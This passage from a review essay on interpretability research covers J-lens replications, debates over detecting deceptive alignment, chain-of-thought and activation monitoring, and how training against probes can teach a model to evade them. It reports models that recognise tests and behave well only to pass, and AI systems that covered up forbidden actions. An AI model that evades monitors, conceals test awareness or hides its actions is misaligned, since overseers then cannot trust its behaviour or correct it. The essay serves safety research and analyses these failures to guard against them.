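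On 8 July, two days after the linkpost, *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't* compared the J-lens with natural language autoencoders (NLAs). An NLA resembles an SAE with a text description in the middle. One part turns an activation into text, and another is trained to rebuild the activation from that text. An NLA can describe ideas that need several words, whereas the J-lens lists single tokens. However, an NLA takes much more compute to train, and its descriptions can include false details. In this study, one NLA mentioned the Batman franchise when the concept was an emotion.

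The author added vectors for concepts such as "elephants" and "loneliness" to Llama-3.3-70B's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The author split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. In the main result, the model named the concept 80% of the time from the inside part and never from the outside part, while the NLA named it every time from either part.

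This looks like strong support for the paper, but the author chose the boundary after seeing results. The study defined the inside part by the *r* directions with the largest effect on the output, not by the paper's sparse combinations. At *r* = 200, this part held about 6% of the variance, close to the paper's figure for similar vectors. A first test with six concepts went as expected, but with 16 concepts the model named the concept from the outside part about half the time and never from the inside part. The author then tried other values of *r* and settled on 2,000.

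The outside part also made the concept's token at least several hundred thousand times more likely in neutral text, on average. It is hard to call such a direction unsayable, so the split may have wrongly left much of the relevant content in the outside part. The post is useful evidence that NLAs can read injected concepts, but it is weak evidence about where the J-space ends, which readers can tell only because the author described the failed attempt.

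*Small models have a global workspace*, posted on 15 July, had a better design. Its author fixed the tests and thresholds before collecting most of the data, and ran Anthropic's code on five small models using a desktop computer and free cloud services. The main test swapped the intermediate concept in two-step questions that the model had answered correctly.

| Model | Parameters | Correct answers | Successful swaps |
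|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 7 of 90 | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 15 of 90 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 8 of 90 | 3 of 8 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 28 of 90 | 11 of 28 |
| Qwen3, before chat training | 1.7 billion | 37 of 90 | 18 of 37 |

The samples are small, but the difference between 0 of 22 and 32 of 73 is very unlikely to be chance. The last row also supports the paper's finding that the J-space exists before a model learns to act as an assistant. The author also concluded that modern training matters and size does not, but the data cannot show this because every Qwen3 model tested is larger than both GPT-2 models. The author did not compare these swaps with swaps of the answer, the check that had caused trouble in Nanda's replication.

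*J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, and using 150 text sequences instead of 30 made little difference. No swaps succeeded in GPT-2 either, so the result may reflect that model more than the method. The post also examined another user's suggestion that J-lens rankings partly reflect how common a token is. A post of 17 September makes a similar claim in its title, "The J-lens offset is the model's token frequency". If so, a common word near the top of a list is weaker evidence about the activation than a rare one.

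It is also unclear why the J-lens finds almost nothing in the first third of the network. There may be nothing to find, or the method may fail there. *R-lens*, posted on 5 August, at least partly supports the second explanation. The R-lens leaves the model's computation unchanged but treats some of its multiplying factors as constants when calculating the Jacobian, which reduces the build-up of errors. According to the post, it gives clearer readings in early layers and detects relevant concepts that the J-lens misses. The released *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* include matching pairs of the two lenses, each made from 25 prompts, so others can compare them. Testing whether the model uses those concepts in its early layers would still require swaps like those in the paper, because clearer readings alone would not show this.

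The test most relevant to safety was in a comment on the linkpost. The commenter gave Qwen2.5-7B multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning did not mention the hint. The commenter then tried to detect from the J-lens whether the model had followed the hint. On 282 held-out examples, the J-lens did no better than counting words in the transcript. The commenter still thought the J-lens was good for suggesting hypotheses, as did Nanda.

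This was one behavior in one fairly small model, but the paper had no comparable test of how often the J-lens misses a hidden behavior or raises a false alarm. The tag page lists two later posts on the subject, "A Topic Detector, Not a Lie Detector" (11 August) and "J-space auditing might be unreliable" (16 September). Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough, because a model might carry out a well-practiced harmful behavior without using it.

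## The argument over whether interpretability makes AI safer

Researchers hoped to make AI safer by inspecting its internals long before they could find the word "fake" in a model's activations. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger set out the case for this approach as he understood it from long exchanges with Olah. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can.) Olah listed four ways interpretability could help, in order of importance.

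The first was auditing, in which developers would inspect a model before releasing it and, if it had learned something dangerous, discard it and try again. Olah's team at OpenAI measured its progress with a game. One researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it labeled any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another then had to identify the change by examining the network's internals, without looking at its mistakes.

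Olah also hoped that people who understood why networks work would design them deliberately instead of by trial and error. During training, they could give a model feedback on how it reached an answer. His last idea was to use AI as a microscope. People would train a model to predict data, study what it had learned and act on that knowledge themselves, so the model would never have to act. Olah doubted that models used this way could compete with AI agents.

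All of this depends on people being able to understand a large network thoroughly. Olah thought they could, although the explanation might be as long as the code at the core of an operating system. He had noticed that better image models tended to have clearer concepts. He expected this to continue until about human level, when models would begin to use concepts alien to us.

In March 2022 Neel Nanda's "A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability" listed 20 ways interpretability might make AI safer. One was detecting deception, which Nanda thought might take much less than a complete understanding of the model. Hubinger was less hopeful. His "A transparency and interpretability tech tree", from June 2022, describes eight levels of progress, and only the top two offer a way to deal with deceptive models. A critic judged in 2023 that the field had reached level two.

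### Could inspection find a deceptive model?

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël concentrated on deceptive alignment, in which a model with other goals strategically behaves well while people are watching. One plan for catching it was to list every feature in a model and look for dangerous ones. He thought this would fail even with a perfect list, because single features are not dangerous. A feature that responds to guns may only mean the model can recognize a gun. Hacking is an ability of the whole system and may depend on many features that are harmless on their own.

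The first two papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for language models came out within two months and made such lists look far more achievable. In a later review of the post, Charbel-Raphaël cited SAEs as a main reason he had become more optimistic about the field. But SAEs do not answer his objection because, as Sharkey noted, they do not show how features interact.

He also quoted Hubinger's argument that a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, just as a robot that cleans factories has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Inspectors would then find no plan, but the model might still seize power when it got the chance. This is a strong argument against relying on one audit before release, but a weaker one against monitoring a model in use, because the decision to deceive should then be somewhere in its activations.

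Hubinger drew a different conclusion, replying in the comments that the other ways of detecting and preventing deception were even harder. He was skeptical about reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, because a deceptive model doesn't have to write down its deception legibly.

Charbel-Raphaël had more faith in this method. He expected that the first human-level systems could not plan anything as complex as a takeover without writing out some of their reasoning, which people could monitor more easily than activations. He gave a set of hypotheses along these lines a 60% chance, while Fabien Roger, who had proposed them, gave them 20%. They disagreed partly about how much of their reasoning future models would put into words, which nobody could settle in 2023.

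### Would simpler methods do as well?

Stephen Casper had made a more practical complaint in February 2023, in a series of posts called "The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence". The title reflects the idea that an engineer judges a tool by what it can do. Casper thought that safety researchers had produced few useful applications of interpretability, held it to a lower standard than other methods, and overlooked relevant work outside their community.

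Charbel-Raphaël agreed, citing the example of researchers who had recently found effective attacks on leading chatbots without interpreting the models' internals. He suspected that the safety community would have been wildly excited if interpretability researchers had achieved the same thing. As a general rule, he suggested, whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it.

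Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed in the comments. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it, so it was a mistake to demand such a list from a young science. Charbel-Raphaël answered that the same argument would justify almost any research. He was right that people can't use unknown benefits to decide how many researchers should work on a subject. Ngo agreed that newcomers were probably choosing interpretability too often. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects on the ARENA course were about interpretability, although one of the organizers replied that the projects were mainly meant to teach engineering.

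The evidence since then is mixed. Google DeepMind's negative results of March 2025 fit the general rule well, because a simple probe beat the SAEs at detecting harmful requests. The best evidence against the rule comes from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents investigating a model deliberately trained to be misaligned did better with NLAs than with other tools. This test is close to Olah's auditing game. Anthropic also used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not say so.

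These results show that interpretability has become useful for at least one job outside its own research. They don't establish that audits are reliable, because an intentionally misaligned model may be easier to diagnose than one that went wrong by accident. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose judging all interpretability work by whether it helps people make concrete decisions, and say that concern about the field's lack of practical impact is growing.

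### Could success be dangerous?

Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, had raised a different worry in April 2023, that if researchers came to understand AI systems well, others could use that knowledge to build more powerful ones. So he urged them to keep such findings private. Charbel-Raphaël added that developers would probably use the knowledge for performance first, because performance is much easier to measure than safety. He pointed out that engineers had used a method very similar to the logit lens to make models run faster, not to oversee them.

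Olah had accepted part of this in 2019. He thought the main question was whether people who understand networks can design better ones than automated trial and error can. If they can, interpretability will speed up AI, but developers will also know much more about what they are building. If they can't, it will speed up AI much less but still be useful for audits. Hubinger reports that Olah was willing to bet that the benefits would outweigh the harm. The argument is only about design, so it does not cover findings that make existing models cheaper to run but no easier to understand.

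Charbel-Raphaël later decided that he had probably been wrong about this danger, because interpretability had done little to make models more capable. He kept to his other main point, that interpretability is not enough. People understand very well how nuclear weapons work, but the weapons are still dangerous. He acknowledged that nobody in the debate had claimed that interpretability was enough, but the point affects priorities, and he wanted more people to work on regulation and on slowing AI development. He continued the argument that October in a published dialogue with the researcher Lucius Bushnaq.

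### The pragmatic and ambitious visions

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that people can't stop the progress of AI but can steer it. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

In a May 2025 post titled "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI", Nanda argued for using interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. This was a notable change for Nanda, whose 200 open problems had drawn many people into the field.

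On 1 December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now starts from a problem that matters for AGI safety and chooses a proxy task, a measurable task on which success would show real progress on the problem. It tries simple methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its chain of thought, and invents new ones only when those fail. Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but the team advises them to set a time limit and check their findings on a proxy task.

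Their main example came from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to 0%. This result was misleading because the model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well in order to pass. A team led by Jack Lindsey took a direction *v* in the activations that represented awareness of being tested and subtracted some of it while the model ran, replacing each activation *h* with *h* − α*v*. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%.

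The team corrected a misleading result about a model that Anthropic was about to release, without needing to understand most of the network. But 8% is only a rough figure, because the subtraction removed the problem only partly and may have changed the model's behavior in other ways. Nanda later raised the concern about other changes in behavior for a similar experiment in the global workspace paper.

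The DeepMind team also drew on their own mistakes. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations from a given number of features. The error shrank, but the team could not say what that meant in practice. They learned far more from the comparison with probes, which tested a clear prediction.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), writing in a personal capacity. Gao compared testing a model from the outside to debugging software by printing out a few values at a time. Each test gives a little information, which may be misleading. A debugger lets programmers see what the program is doing, and they often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao also argued that AGI will probably be very different from current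 models, and that developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

Gao's evidence was that explanations have become much simpler. In 2022 researchers studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit that favors "Mary" contained more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500. For behaviors of roughly similar complexity, Gao and colleagues found circuits with only about half a dozen channels and neurons. To check each circuit, they replaced everything outside it with its average value, and the model could still do the task.

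The comparison makes the new method look better than it is, as Gao partly concedes. The 2022 researchers explained a model that already existed, whereas OpenAI trained new ones to be easier to interpret. The result is good evidence that developers can build small networks whose workings people understand, but much weaker evidence that anyone can explain a leading model. Gao's modest next target is an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

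The recommendations are more compatible than the titles suggest. Nanda and colleagues do not want ambitious work to stop, and Gao accepts that a full understanding may be impossible. Both want objective measures of progress, but they disagree about what to measure. Gao thinks it is enough to measure the quality of an explanation. For example, researchers can replace a feature's real activations with those its explanation predicts and see whether the model still performs well. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest versions of such tests, so there is plenty of room to improve. The DeepMind team would also want to know what people can do with a better-scoring explanation.

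DeepMind's experience in 2024 is a good reason for that demand. Gao's tests are harder to satisfy than the reconstruction scores that misled the team, but nobody knows what score on either would be high enough for safety. Proxy tasks also favor methods that work on today's models, and some of those may stop working when the models change. Which approach is better therefore depends a lot on how different AGI is from today's models and how soon it arrives, since research that may take ten years is of little use to a team that expects AGI within a few.

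Commenters criticized both positions. One asked Gao what full understanding would mean, since nobody can hold every detail of a large model in mind. The commenter argued that even a complete answer to one question would require proof that nothing elsewhere in the network changes that answer. The commenter also saw little reason to call the goal ambitious if it is only to give better answers than other methods do.

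In a comment on the DeepMind post, Ngo repeated his 2023 objection, with Newton and Darwin as new examples. He argued that they could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and would have done worse if they had considered only projects likely to prove useful within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), Jacob Steinhardt wrote that both visions got something important right but also missed something.

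### Training a model against the tools

Olah's idea of giving a model feedback on its reasoning has become one of the most disputed uses of interpretability. He and his co-authors had warned from the start that a model might learn to fool the people inspecting it. Suppose a probe gives each activation *h* a score *p*(*h*) for deception, and developers add this score to the training loss:

*L* = *L*(task) + λ*p*(*h*)

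Training a model to lower its score on a deception probe can make the model less deceptive, or it can change the activations so that the probe no longer detects the deception. Both reduce the penalty by the same amount, so the loss does not favor honesty. In the second case, developers also lose their warning sign without knowing it. For this reason, many people in AI safety call such training "the most forbidden technique".

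In February 2026 Steven Byrnes published a conditional defense of the technique, and the title of a July post, "The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden", makes a similar point. The argument above shows that the training can go wrong but not that it always will, so an absolute ban is hard to justify on that basis. The risk should depend on how strongly the model is trained against the tool, and on whether the model can more easily change its behavior or its activations.

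A commenter on Gao's post argued that developers put less pressure on a tool when they use it to compare approaches and keep the best than when they train against it. Using a probe to choose the best of eight finished models, for example, passes on at most three bits of information from the probe, while training with the probe in the loss can use its score to adjust all the weights over thousands of steps. The commenter also thought that ambitious interpretability might stand up better to this pressure, because researchers could find out why a model was misbehaving and correct the cause. This is a good argument for trying, but it depends on a deeper understanding than researchers have now.

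Any exception would also need an independent check, such as a second monitor that developers never use in training. Even that may not be enough. A post on LessWrong's list from 29 July 2026 is titled "Held-out Monitors Sometimes Degrade, Even When Not Trained Against". It may be safer to leave the tools out of the training signal. In the global workspace paper, Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on its written reflections and used the J-lens only afterward, to see what had changed.

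### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic had been the best-known supporter of the ambitious approach. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described the company's work on superposition as the foundation for much larger goals. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed course over the past year. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies how models think at levels of abstraction other than individual components.

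This brings Anthropic closer to DeepMind's position, though for different stated reasons. The DeepMind team emphasized how far away full reverse-engineering still seemed, while Lindsey emphasizes how much safety teams now need interpretability, partly because chains of thought are becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

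That weakens the alternative Charbel-Raphaël preferred in 2023. His prediction could still be right, because a plan as complex as a takeover might require written reasoning. But as models do more of their thinking internally, people who read only the text will miss more of that thinking, even if the models aren't trying to hide anything.

Another reason is that there are now real incidents to investigate. Lindsey mentions AI systems that attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was thinking and why it acted, which its outputs alone may not reveal. The team also wants to predict the effects of alignment training because it "often generalizes poorly", in Lindsey's words, and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

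For monitoring, the team plans to rely more on methods that read activations directly. These methods are not yet a proven replacement for reading the chain of thought, and Lindsey says the work includes evaluating, improving and deploying them.
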